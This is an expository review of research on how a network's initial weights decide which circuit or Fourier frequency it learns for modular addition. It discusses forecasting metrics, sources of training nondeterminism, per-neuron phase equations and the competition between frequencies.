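In the networks studied in this 2026 paper, three circuits compete to do the same job, one spanning layers 1 and 2, one spanning layers 1 and 3, and one spanning layers 2 and 3. To test the simplest rule, that a circuit wins when its own weights start large, the experimenters set one starting value in the circuit of layers 1 and 2 and one in the circuit of layers 2 and 3. The circuit of layers 2 and 3 followed the rule, but the circuit of layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both values to be large. The suggested explanation is that a large value in the circuit of layers 2 and 3 strengthens that circuit, which then suppresses the circuit of layers 1 and 3. A prediction based only on each circuit's own starting weights would miss this interaction.

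Finally, researchers should test the rule on another task, or at least with a different network width or p. Qin and colleagues repeated their experiment on a task where the network had to change the tense of a sentence's verb, and got matching results.

### Why 72 percent accuracy can be almost worthless

In a hypothetical example, 70% of earlier runs under fixed settings learned algorithm A and 30% learned B. A forecaster proposes a rule that predicts from a run's initial weights which algorithm it will learn. An experimenter then trains 100 new runs, of which 70 learn A and 30 learn B. The rule is right for 72 of the 100.

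If 70 of 100 runs learned A and 30 learned B, always predicting A would be right 70 times. Suppose the rule predicted B for only ten runs, and six of those learned B. On the ten runs where it differed from the constant answer, the rule was right six times and wrong four times. A fair coin gives six or more heads in ten throws 38% of the time, so this is no evidence that the rule works. The rule also missed 24 of the 30 runs that learned B. With 1,000 runs and the same proportions, the rule would be right in 60 of 100 disagreements. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 throws less than 3% of the time, so the rule would probably contain some information, but very little. For the same reason, nobody can judge the 83.8% accuracy of a classifier that predicts surviving frequencies, discussed later, without knowing the base rate.

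Accuracy can also hide useful information, because it ignores how confident a forecast is. The Brier score takes confidence into account. The forecaster gives a probability q that a run will learn A, and the outcome y is 1 if it does and 0 if it learns B:

Brier score = average of (q − y)² over all runs

Lower scores are better. The first forecaster ignores the weights and says 70% every time, which scores (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) ÷ 100 = 0.21. The second uses the weights to divide the runs into two groups of 50. This forecaster says 90% for one group, in which 45 runs learn A, and 50% for the other, in which 25 learn A. The score is (45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.5²) ÷ 100 = 0.17.

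| Forecast | Correct out of 100 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every run | 70 | 0.21 |
| 90% for half the runs, 50% for the rest | 70 | 0.17 |
| The 72% rule, stated with certainty | 72 | 0.28 |

The second forecaster names the right algorithm no more often than the first, but has found a group of runs that almost always learn A. The 72% rule has the highest accuracy but the worst score, because it assigns 100% probability to the wrong algorithm in the 28 runs it gets wrong.

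### Separating the initial weights from other randomness

A rule based on initial weights can predict the outcome only as far as those weights determine it. Training programs also draw random batches, the small groups of examples used to calculate each step, and often alter the examples at random. The hardware adds noise too, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the last digits of the total.

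Fixing the seeds does not remove this last source of variation. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that networks trained on a GPU still differed when they had the same initial weights and the same batches. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that networks trained on CPUs for 10,000 steps had identical weights when all other randomness was fixed.

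In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) gave each source of randomness its own seed, then trained 100 networks while varying one source and holding the others constant. The graphics processor's low-level operations have no seed, so they switched that noise on or off. Turning it off reduced speed by about 15%. The networks classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories.

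| Source varied | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level operations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Varying any one of the four sources produces nearly as much variation as varying them all. If their effects were independent and added up, varying all four would instead give a standard deviation of about 0.47, the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. Summers and Dinneen then changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and got roughly as much variation.

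If runs that differ only in their initial weights learn different algorithms, then the initial weights can change the outcome, but varying only the data order might change it just as often. The sorting study of Gatmiry and colleagues kept the data order fixed, so it leaves open whether the same initial weights would lead to the same algorithm under another order.

An experimenter can test whether the initial weights or the data order decides which algorithm a run learns by varying them independently, for example by training all 100 combinations of ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders. If one of the two decides the outcome, the ten runs that share it will learn the same algorithm. If runs that share weights disagree, and so do runs that share an order, the outcome depends on the combination or on hardware noise. Repeating a few combinations exactly will show how much is noise. *Interpreting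 learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the seeds for initial weights and data order independently, though to study how the loss changed during training rather than which algorithm was learned.

### When the outcome becomes fixed

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for the point in training after which small disturbances stop mattering. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it and changed the copy's weights slightly. Then they trained both networks to the end with the same batches, the same random changes to the images and no hardware noise. Without the disturbance, the two networks finished identical, so any difference at the end came from the disturbance.

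Their main experiments used ResNet-20, an image network with twenty layers, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. To compare the finished twins, they moved in a straight line from the weights θ of one to the weights θ′ of the other and calculated the loss L at eleven evenly spaced points, including the ends. The loss barrier is the largest rise above the level expected from the two ends:

barrier = maximum over α of [L(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1−α)L(θ′)]

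Here α runs from 0 to 1. If there is no barrier, the twins lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. A high barrier means they have reached different minima, even if both classify images equally well.

Kwok and colleagues found that a disturbance of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights, applied at the start of training, reliably produced a large barrier, even when it changed only one weight. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at step 125. Halfway through training, only disturbances of about 10% of the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier. Using a wider network with fewer layers made training more stable, as did raising the step size more slowly at the start, but combining the two did not remove the sensitivity at initialization.

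The single-weight disturbance was smaller than ordinary hardware noise, so two runs with the same seed on an ordinary GPU may end in different basins.

Summers and Dinneen had found no such early window. When they trained networks identically for 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let the random sources vary, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the sources varied from the start. The results could differ because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once, while Summers and Dinneen kept the noise on until the end of training. Kwok and colleagues also measured the barrier between networks, while Summers and Dinneen measured the spread in accuracy. Networks in the same basin can still disagree about individual images, and Jordan's results suggest that small differences in accuracy reveal little about the network as a whole. The spread in accuracy is therefore a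 poor guide to when a run settles on an algorithm, and the barrier is at best an indirect one.

### How long networks retain their initialization

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, asked how long the overall scale of the initial weights keeps affecting the result. They multiplied the random initial weights of a nine-layer image network by each of 25 factors from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten seeds per factor, and trained for 300 passes through CIFAR-10. They measured memory of the initial scale as the gap between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across the 25 scales.

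With plain gradient descent, a small step size and batches of 128 images, average accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a gap of 26.4 points, although all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training examples. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. With AdamW and the related methods Adam and Muon, the gap was 4.0 to 4.7 points. Plain gradient descent closed the gap and reached 94.2% accuracy when combined with momentum, larger steps, weight decay and random changes to the images.

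A problem with two weights shows why longer training may not help. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct answer requires ab = 1. Gradient descent with very small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged, because the slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the other weight. A network that starts with a² − b² = 0 can end at a = 1 and b = 1, while one that starts with a² − b² = 3.75 can end at a = 2 and b = 0.5. Both give the right answer, so further training without weight decay doesn't move the second toward the first. Weight decay of strength λ does, because it multiplies a² − b² by e^(−2λt) over training time t.

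Das and colleagues measure forgetting by accumulated regularization instead of the number of steps. For weight decay, this is λ times the sum of the step sizes η. In their experiments with batches of 128, the gap was still 17.4 points at a total of about 0.94, but fell to less than one point at about 4.7. For plain gradient descent without weight decay, they use the sum of η² divided by the batch size, which stays tiny when the steps are small. They derived these formulas for much simpler networks, so they present them as a way to organize the results.

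Training can erase the effect of the initial weights' scale without erasing their effect on which solution the network learns. In the two-weight problem, a = −1 and b = −1 is also a solution. Without weight decay, gradient descent with very small steps reaches the positive solution if a + b starts above zero and the negative one if it starts below. Mild weight decay makes the two weights equal in size and slightly smaller, but it never turns one solution into the other. The frequency a neuron learns might likewise depend on its initial weights long after their scale has stopped mattering, and Das and colleagues' measure would not detect that dependence.

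### What early sensitivity means for forecasts

The twin experiment does not rule out predicting the algorithm from initial weights alone. If changing one weight sends a network to another minimum, no summary of the initial weights, such as a magnitude for each frequency, can identify which minimum it will reach. But many different minima may share an algorithm, so a summary might still identify the algorithm.

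In some tasks the minima do correspond to strategies. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compares language models after further training on text classification. Models that behaved alike on diagnostic sentences had no barrier between them, while barriers tended to separate models that behaved differently. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, for example, models in some basins relied on shared words and models in others relied on syntax.

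Modular addition is a likely counterexample. A network that uses frequency 3 and one that uses frequency 5 may run symmetric copies of the same algorithm, yet the average of their weights need not solve the task. Kwok and colleagues tried to rule out harmless differences by reordering one twin's neurons to match the other's. This did not lower the barriers, which they took as evidence that the twins compute different functions. But reordering neurons cannot turn frequency 3 into frequency 5, which requires relabelling the numbers, so the test would leave a barrier between these two networks.

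A more direct experiment would start several runs from the same initial weights, vary the data order or the noise, and record the algorithm each run learns. In the invented example, where 70% of runs learn one algorithm and 30% learn the other, two unrelated runs agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If runs that share their initial weights also agree only 58% of the time, a forecast based on those weights can't improve on the base rate. If they agree 82% of the time instead, and every starting point is equally uncertain, then each starting point leads to its more likely algorithm 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and no rule based on initial weights alone can be right more often than that.

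A forecaster who finds this limit too low can make the forecast later in training. In the twin experiment, most of the sensitivity disappeared within the first 125 steps, so a rule that uses the weights at step 125 may do much better than one that uses them at step 0. The later forecast predicts less, though, because part of the training has already happened. The forecaster should state the step at which they made the forecast and report how well the same rule does at step 0.

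## How initial weights decide which frequency a single neuron learns

A neuron that learns addition modulo 23 can settle on any of eleven frequencies. If its initial weights determine which one, it should be possible to predict the frequency from those weights before training starts. For a simplified network, He and colleagues derived a rule that does this. The rule follows from three short equations, which also show when it applies.

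### Why the task favors no frequency

The earlier example modulo 11 used a relabelling that preserves every correct sum and exchanges the frequencies. In general, renaming each number t as m × t turns frequency k into k ÷ m, with division modulo p. When p is prime, for any two frequencies there is an m that turns the first into the second.

Training has the same symmetry. Suppose one network trains on the whole table, with initial weights drawn independently and from the same distribution for every number. A second network trains from the same initial weights, shuffled to match the new names. The loss doesn't depend on the numbers' names, so every slope moves along with its weight, and so does every step of gradient descent. AdamW preserves the match too, because it applies the same formula to each weight separately. The two networks therefore remain shuffled copies of each other throughout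 training. If a neuron in one learns frequency 3, its counterpart in the other learns, say, frequency 5.

The two sets of initial weights were equally likely. Over many seeds, a given neuron must therefore learn each frequency equally often, which for p = 23 means one time in eleven. Only the particular initial weights can determine which frequency it learns in a given run. If all the weights in a network of this kind started at exactly zero, it would never learn any frequency, because all its gradients would be zero.

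Training on only part of the table can also make some frequencies more common than others. If the experimenter holds back a quarter of the table, renaming the numbers turns the remaining pairs into a different set, so the argument no longer applies. Some frequencies may suit the remaining pairs better than others. If each run draws its own random split, the frequencies are still equally common across runs, but runs that share a split may learn a few of them more often. An experimenter who fixes the split and varies only the initial weights should therefore measure the base rate instead of assuming 9%.

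### Two waves per neuron

The main experiments of He and colleagues used the whole table for p = 23 and a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The network has no separate embedding. Each neuron adds its incoming weights for the two inputs x and y, applies its activation function (here ReLU) to the total, and passes the result to the 23 possible answers through 23 outgoing weights. After training, the outgoing weights trace a wave just as the incoming ones do, with the same frequency. With w = 2πk/p as before:

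incoming weight for the number t = a·cos(wt + φ)

outgoing weight for the answer t = b·cos(wt + ψ)

Here a and b are the magnitudes of the two waves (they no longer stand for the inputs), and φ and ψ are their phases. In the trained networks, ψ was almost exactly 2φ in every neuron.

The doubling is easiest to explain for a neuron that squares its total. Squaring the sum of two waves, one in x and one in y, each with phase φ, produces a term proportional to cos(w(x+y) + 2φ), a wave in x+y with twice the original phase. The outgoing weights multiply this term by cos(wc + ψ) for each possible answer c. The product favors the right answer, c = x + y, most strongly when ψ = 2φ. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far the neuron is from meeting this condition.

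Real networks rarely use squares as activation functions, so He and colleagues tested whether studying them was justified. They took a network trained with ReLU and replaced the activation function without further training. With squares or absolute values, the network still got every sum right. With cubes or no activation function, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing. This happens because ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 terms cancel out across neurons whose phases are evenly spread, so the trained network depends on |x|/2, which ignores the sign of x, as a square does. This result supports using squares to describe the trained network, but a network trained with squares might still develop differently during training.

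### Equations for tiny weights

When all the weights are tiny, every score is close to zero and the network gives each of the p answers a probability close to 1/p. At that stage a neuron can raise the right answer above the average whatever the other neurons do, so each neuron develops on its own. For a neuron that squares its total, the reduction in loss that it contributes, summed over all p² pairs of inputs, is approximately

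gain = (p²/2) × sum over all frequencies of a²·b·cos D

Each frequency has its own a, b and D, and products of waves with different frequencies cancel over the full table, so no frequency affects any other. When part of the table is missing, the cancellation is incomplete, so the choice of training examples can favor one frequency.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the gain. Rewriting those changes in terms of magnitudes and phases gives, for every frequency separately,

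da/dt = 2p·a·b·cos D

db/dt = p·a²·cos D

dφ/dt = −2p·b·sin D

dψ/dt = p·(a²/b)·sin D

where t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by a very small step size. Since D is 2φ − ψ, its rate of change is twice the third line minus the fourth:

dD/dt = −p·(4b + a²/b)·sin D

He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket in their main text, but the plus sign in their appendix is correct. The two phases turn in opposite directions, so both movements reduce the misalignment. When a and b are equal, the misalignment closes at a rate of 5p·b·sin D, whereas the minus sign would give 3p·b·sin D. In a simulation of the main text's version, the phases would still align, but too slowly.

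A conserved quantity confirms the sign. The logarithm of a²·b·sin D changes at the rate

4p·b·cos D + p·(a²/b)·cos D − p·(4b + a²/b)·cos D = 0

so a²·b·sin D keeps its initial value throughout this stage. With a minus in the bracket, the terms would not cancel. The quantity a² − 2b² also stays constant, so as both magnitudes grow, a approaches √2 times b.

These two constants describe most of what happens to a wave. As its magnitudes a and b grow, its misalignment D must shrink to keep a²·b·sin D fixed. Most of the growth comes after the phases have aligned. If a and b start equal, for example, b has grown only 3.7-fold by the time sin D has fallen to a hundredth of its initial value.

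A wave that starts with a misalignment of more than 90 degrees shrinks at first because cos D is negative, but if a and b start equal, b stays above 71% of its initial value. The misalignment keeps falling, and once it is below 90 degrees the wave grows back through the same sizes. A wave that starts at 120 degrees is back to its original size when it reaches 60 degrees, and from then on it behaves exactly like one that started at 60. A large initial misalignment therefore delays a wave's growth but doesn't eliminate the wave, except in the extremely unlikely case of exactly 180 degrees.

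### How a small lead becomes a large one

Take a neuron with p = 23 and two frequencies, both already aligned, so that D = 0 and a = √2·b for each. The second equation becomes db/dt = 2p·b², which has the solution

b(t) = b₀ / (1 − 2p·b₀·t)

Let the output magnitude b start at 0.0020 for one frequency and 0.0018 for the other.

| Training time | Leading frequency | Trailing frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
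| 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 | 1.11 |
| 9.8 | 0.020 | 0.0095 | 2.1 |
| 10.8 | 0.20 | 0.017 | 12 |

The leading wave takes 9.8 units of time to grow tenfold and only one more unit to grow tenfold again. This growth is faster than exponential, although He and colleagues call it exponential. If the waves grew exponentially at a shared rate, the ratio of their sizes would stay at 1.11. But each wave's relative growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger wave always grows proportionally faster and the ratio increases without limit.

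The equations are not valid for the last row, because they assume that the network still gives every answer about the same probability. If all 512 neurons had waves as large as the leader's, spread over the frequencies as in the trained networks, the right answer would outscore most wrong ones by only 0.004 after tenfold growth but by about 4 after hundredfold growth. By then the network would be getting many sums right and the gradient would have changed.

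The leading wave also does not slow the trailing wave's growth. According to the formula, the leading wave becomes infinite at time 10.9 and the trailing one at 12.1. Something outside these equations has to stop the trailing wave, such as weight decay or a gradient that shrinks as the answers improve. In this account, the leading wave wins if it is far ahead when that happens.

### Magnitude against misalignment

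Corollary 6.1 of the paper is the formal version of the rule. It assumes squared activations, the full table, gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and tiny initial weights. It also assumes that every frequency within a neuron starts with the same magnitude, κ, in both layers, so that only the random phases differ. The frequency with the smallest misalignment then comes to dominate the others, to any chosen degree, within a time of order log p ÷ (p·κ). This holds with probability approaching 1 as p grows. Misalignment here means the distance of D from zero in either direction. The paper defines it as the larger of D and 360° − D, but the result makes sense only with the smaller.

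Equal magnitudes make the theorem easier to prove, but they leave out a large part of what distinguishes one frequency from another in practice. Solving the equations numerically, with a and b equal at the start, gives a sense of how much a bad phase costs:

| Initial misalignment | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the wave becomes infinite, relative to 0° | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.45 |

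Multiplying both initial magnitudes by some factor divides the time by the same factor, so the lower row also shows how many times larger the magnitudes must be to make up for the misalignment. A wave that starts 60 degrees out of alignment takes the same time as a perfectly aligned one if its initial magnitudes are only 8% larger.

With eleven random phases, the smallest misalignment is 15 degrees on average and the next smallest is 30, a difference that changes the time a wave takes to become infinite by less than 2%. Magnitudes vary far more. When the initial weights are independent random numbers, the magnitudes of a neuron's frequencies have a standard deviation of about half their mean. The equations therefore imply that in an ordinary network, differences in magnitude should decide most of the time which frequency a neuron learns, and misalignment should matter mainly for waves that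 start more than about 90 degrees out of alignment. Calculating from a, b and D when each wave would become infinite, and picking the earliest, should predict the learned frequency better than picking the one with the smallest misalignment.

Under the paper's informal statement of the rule, the winning frequency is the one with the largest initial magnitudes and the smallest misalignment. Often no frequency has both, in which case this version of the rule doesn't determine the winner.

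### From squares to ReLU

Squaring makes the mathematics tractable, but He and colleagues report that it often makes training unstable. A few neurons whose phases happen to be favorable grow so fast that they dominate the output, while the rest barely develop. This is the same runaway growth as in the worked example, but between neurons.

ReLU weakens the runaway effect. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights doubles its output, whereas with a square activation it would quadruple the output. While the weights are tiny, a ReLU neuron that carries one aligned wave therefore grows exponentially, at a relative rate independent of its size, so a neuron that starts 1.11 times as large as a similar one stays 1.11 times as large. The frequencies within one ReLU neuron also affect each other, because together they determine which inputs activate it. If one frequency's lead over the others widens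 within the neuron, it must do so through this interaction, which the equations for square activations omit.

Part of the interaction is known. He and colleagues started ReLU neurons with a single frequency each and watched small amounts leak into its multiples. A neuron that started with frequency 1 had, after 30,000 steps, small waves of frequencies 3 and 5 in its incoming weights and of frequencies 2 and 3 in its outgoing ones. They also proved that the push toward the r-th multiple is of the order of 1/r² times the push on the main frequency, and that an aligned main wave grows without changing phase. (Their proposition restricts the outgoing weights to odd multiples, which contradicts the frequency 2 in their own plot. The restriction seems to belong to the incoming weights.)

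A ReLU neuron that has one frequency thus keeps it, apart from the leakage. There is less evidence about which frequency a ReLU neuron ends up with when it starts with all eleven. The trained ReLU networks did end up with one frequency per neuron, so some selection took place, but the paper's direct evidence for the selection rule comes from a simplified network with squared activations and small initial weights. The paper tracks all the frequencies in one neuron of that network, where the winner started fairly large and fairly well aligned. It also maps how large a wave becomes after 10,000 steps from different starting points. These results confirm that the equations describe the simplified network, but they don't show how often the rule would correctly predict a neuron's frequency in an ordinary one.

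Measuring that rate would take little compute, because a single run with 512 neurons provides 512 forecasts. Random guessing would get about 47 of them right, so 70 correct forecasts would be well beyond chance if the neurons are independent early in training. An intervention could then test the effect of phase separately from that of magnitude. Adding half a turn to the phase of the expected winner's outgoing wave changes a misalignment of 15 degrees to 165 degrees without changing any magnitude. If phase matters in the way the equations imply, the neuron should then usually learn a different frequency.

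### Seeds and frequencies in learned embeddings

There is also evidence from a different kind of network that the seed affects the frequency. Yao and colleagues trained networks with small initial weights on ordinary addition and on modular addition, using ten seeds for each task and keeping the data, architecture and settings fixed. For each seed, they measured the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of numbers and compared these similarities with those that each frequency would produce, given the statistics of the task. The best-matching frequency changed from seed to seed. In one modular-addition run, the numbers lay on a ring in steps of 19, so that 20 followed 1 and 39 followed 20.

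The modular-addition runs fit the symmetry argument. Early in training, all the embeddings pointed in almost the same direction, because every number occurs equally often with every answer and the simplest statistics can't tell the numbers apart. The ring appeared later. (The task was to add two numbers and then 1, but the extra 1 only shifts the labels.)

In ordinary addition, numbers don't wrap around, so renaming them can't exchange the frequencies, and nothing guarantees that the frequencies are equally good. The best-matching frequency still varied with the seed, so seed-dependent frequencies don't prove that the alternatives are symmetric copies. Some frequencies may work only slightly better for a task, and differences in the initial weights can then outweigh that advantage.

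This experiment doesn't test He and colleagues' rule. Yao and colleagues looked for one frequency in the embeddings as a whole instead of one in each neuron, and they considered only frequencies above 10, so a stronger match at a lower frequency would not have counted. They also identified the frequency from the trained embeddings rather than predicting it from the initial ones.

### Races between neurons

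Nothing in the equations for squared activations stops the trailing waves, but a theory of competition between neurons suggests a possible mechanism. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) analyzes ReLU networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. At any moment, each neuron's incoming weights have a target direction that depends on the training examples that activate the neuron and on the errors the network still makes. The weights turn toward the target as they grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on the remaining angle. Neurons that start near their targets therefore become large early. Their growth reduces the network's errors, which weakens the gradient for all the other neurons, so those that have not yet grown stay small.

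Pinson tested this on a two-class task made from CIFAR-10 photographs. The angle between a neuron's initial incoming weights and its target direction largely predicted the final size of the neuron's weights. By step 500, before the loss had dropped, the weights of neurons that had already reached their target directions were becoming larger than the rest.

The paper's title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task about as well by itself if it started from its original weights. He et al. borrow the term "ticket" for the initial magnitudes and misalignment of each frequency in a neuron. Pinson argues that "race" is a better description, because a favorable start helps a neuron arrive before the others. By that standard, the contest between frequencies is also a race, since all the waves grow and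 the first to get large wins.

In the early stage described by He and colleagues, nothing holds the losing frequencies back, but in Pinson's theory the winning frequencies do, by removing the errors that would have made the others grow. The same effect would explain why a wave expected to become large at time 12.1 never does when a competing wave becomes large at 10.9. It could plausibly complete the account of modular addition, but Pinson did not study that task, so it remains untested there.

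The tasks also differ in how much the data alone determine the course of training. In another of Pinson's experiments, the examples formed four clusters at different distances from the origin. The neurons divided into four groups that aligned at four different speeds, and the loss fell in four steps. Someone who knew the data could have expected some directions to be learned before others without looking at the initial weights. The full table for modular addition favors every frequency equally, so it can't be used to predict which ones will come first.

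### From one neuron to the network

Even a perfect rule for single neurons would add little to predicting which frequencies a wide network contains. With 512 independent neurons and eleven equally likely frequencies, about 47 neurons should learn each frequency, and the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible. He and colleagues found all eleven in every run, though the seed determined which neuron learned which frequency. In a network of 20 neurons, by contrast, one or two of the eleven frequencies would typically be missing by chance, and the rule could predict which.

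Using the full set of frequencies has an advantage when the weights can't grow further. He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 neurons of fixed size and evenly spread phases, and varied the number of frequencies.

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| All 11 | 0.000000000000007 |

Each neuron of the squared kind adds a signal for the right answer, along with unwanted terms that depend on its phase. These terms cancel when the phases are spread evenly around the circle. Squeezing all the phases into a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, above the 3.14 from blind guessing. The even spread arises without any coordination between neurons. Random initialization spreads the phases evenly, and training preserves the spread because how far a phase turns depends on the misalignment and the magnitudes but not on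 the phase itself.

When every frequency is present and the network computes 3 + 5 modulo 23, the correct answer, 8, scores 10.5 in suitable units. The answers 6 and 10, which are twice each input, score 4.75, and all the others score −1. The scores for 6 and 10 are higher than the rest because of the Pizza factor, which depends on the distance between the inputs. They stay below half the correct answer's score, so the network is always right once its weights are large enough.

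In the three-stage grokking experiment of He and colleagues, each neuron's leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, which is also selection within neurons. Such selection doesn't explain why the networks of Ding and colleagues kept only a few frequencies. In those networks, all the neurons receive the numbers through the same trained embedding, so a frequency that fades from the embedding fades for every neuron at once. The assumption that each neuron develops on its own therefore doesn't hold for them.

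## How frequencies compete across a whole network

Ding and colleagues trained networks in which all the neurons share one trained embedding, saw most frequencies fade, and made the first direct attempt to predict which ones would survive. They showed that frequencies that start out stronger are more likely to survive, but not that the survivors of a single run can be reliably predicted. Later theories have explained more about how frequencies interact than about which ones survive.

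### From 29 circles to a few

The standard network in these experiments adds numbers modulo 59, so it has 29 possible circles. The embedding gives each number a list of 128 weights. The network joins the two inputs' lists end to end and passes the 256 values through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Training uses 80% of the table and runs for 30,000 steps with AdamW, a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.5.

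Ding and colleagues measured a frequency's strength by splitting each of the embedding's 128 columns into waves and adding up the squared magnitudes at that frequency. They call this total the frequency's signal. The 29 signals start out similar, but by the end of training, three to five are large and the rest are close to zero.

With these settings, weight decay removes 0.5% of every weight in the network at each step, so a circle halves in size every 138 steps unless the gradient rebuilds it. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. As the experimenters raised weight decay from zero, the number of surviving circles gradually fell.

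More circles survived when p was larger and when the embedding had more dimensions. Ding and colleagues compare the dimensions to resources in an ecosystem, which can support more species when resources are plentiful. To support this comparison, they froze the random embedding and trained only the other layers, and found that the test loss was much lower when the embedding had more than 59 dimensions. Extracting a perfect circle from a d-dimensional embedding means choosing 2d numbers that satisfy 2p equations, which is possible for random weights once d reaches p.

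The number of dimensions also affects how much the initial signals differ in strength. For random weights drawn from a normal distribution, the signals have a standard deviation of 25% of their mean with 16 dimensions, but only 9% with 128. More circles may survive in large embeddings simply because fewer of them start with a signal far weaker than average. The experiments don't separate this explanation from the one based on resources.

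### A strong start helps

To test whether initial strength matters, Ding and colleagues generated ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other initial weights and the choice of training examples. A frequency's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with its survival rate, the share of those 50 runs in which it survived.

A frequency's initial signal can correlate much more strongly with survival rates than with individual outcomes. If the chance of survival rose steadily from 4% for the weakest frequency to 24% for the strongest, the correlation between signal and chance would be perfect, yet the best guess for every frequency in every run would be that it will not survive. Ding and colleagues note that frequencies with large initial signals do not always survive, which is why they turned to statistics over many runs.

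The experiment also shows that the embedding alone doesn't determine which frequencies survive. If it did, each frequency in a given embedding would survive in all 50 runs or in none. The remaining variation must come from the other layers' initial weights, the training examples or computational noise. The training examples are a plausible cause because holding back a fifth of the table breaks the symmetry between frequencies, but the experiment changed them together with the weights, so it can't separate their effects.

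Two interventions provide better evidence that a frequency's initial strength affects whether it survives. In the first, the experimenters enlarged or shrank one frequency's signal in a random embedding, then trained the network from there. The frequency survived in nearly 100% of runs when its signal was much larger than the others, and rarely when it was much smaller. These changes were larger than the differences that normally occur. In an unaltered embedding with 128 dimensions, the strongest of the 29 signals typically starts a little under 20% above the average, so other influences can affect the result more.

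In the second intervention, the experimenters built an embedding with only two substantial frequencies. They gave one a signal of s and the other r × s, with r between 0 and 1, and reduced all the others to one millionth. The stronger frequency always survived. The weaker one survived more often as r increased, but sometimes one of the reduced frequencies grew back and survived instead.

These revivals are a problem for any rule based only on initial signals. In the equations He and colleagues derived for a single neuron, a wave grows in proportion to its magnitude, so a wave that starts at zero stays at zero. The network with a shared embedding has other layers with random weights, and the gradient that passes back through them can introduce any frequency into the embedding. This is a likely explanation, but Ding and colleagues left the question open.

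### The 83.8 percent classifier

A frequency's early growth may reflect influences that its initial signal does not, because the gradient also depends on the other layers and on the training examples. Ding and colleagues measured this growth as the change in the signal over one early training step. Most signals shrank because of weight decay, but the frequencies whose signals shrank least were more likely to survive.

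They then plotted each frequency's signal and growth at step 4 and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that here draws a straight line between the frequencies that survived and those that didn't. It classified 83.8% of the frequencies correctly.

That accuracy may be no better than a constant guess. The experiments used p = 59 unless stated otherwise, which gives 29 frequencies. If four survive, guessing that every frequency dies is right for 25 of the 29, or 86.2%. The same guess is 89.7% accurate with three survivors and 82.8% accurate with five. The classifier beats it only if more than 4.7 frequencies survive on average, which is near the top of the reported range.

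The 83.8% accuracy would mean more if the classifier had learned from equal numbers of surviving and dead frequencies, because constant guessing would then score 50%. The paper does not report the proportions. Even if they were equal, and the classifier were right 83.8% of the time for both groups, applying it to a whole network would correctly identify an average of 3.4 of the four survivors but also mislabel 4.1 of the 25 dead frequencies as survivors. Fewer than half the frequencies it labeled as survivors would survive, though that is still well above the base rate of 14%.

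The paper also doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on frequencies that were not used to fit it. The risk of overfitting is modest because there are only two measurements per frequency, but testing on a separate set of runs would remove the doubt. A clearer score would be the number of survivors among the four frequencies that the classifier ranks highest. If four frequencies survive, picking four at random would find 0.55 survivors on average, and predicting that every frequency dies would score zero.

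Step 4 is so early that this is close to a forecast from initialization. In principle, someone could calculate the same growth before training starts, using all the initial weights and the training examples.

### Equations borrowed from ecology

Signal and growth describe each frequency separately. To describe how frequencies affect one another, Ding and colleagues tried the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations of prey x and predators y:

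dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The prey multiply at rate α and the predators die at rate γ. The products xy represent meetings between the two, which reduce the prey and feed the predators. Ding and colleagues replaced the populations with the signals of the frequencies and allowed every signal and every product of two signals to affect every frequency. With 29 frequencies, each equation has 29 linear terms and 435 products, and the system has 13,456 coefficients.

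The equations matched the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but this was overfitting. When the researchers used them to calculate a whole trajectory from its starting point, small errors accumulated and the calculation became unstable. They therefore dropped the products and kept a linear system:

dx/dt = Ax + b

Here x is the list of signals, A is a 29 × 29 table of coefficients and b is a list of constants. This system has 870 coefficients, counting the constants, and reproduced the trajectories well. It did nearly as well when fitted with Lasso, which penalizes large coefficients and sets most of them to zero. Some of the remaining coefficients were positive and others negative, which Ding and colleagues interpret as cooperation between some circles and competition between others.

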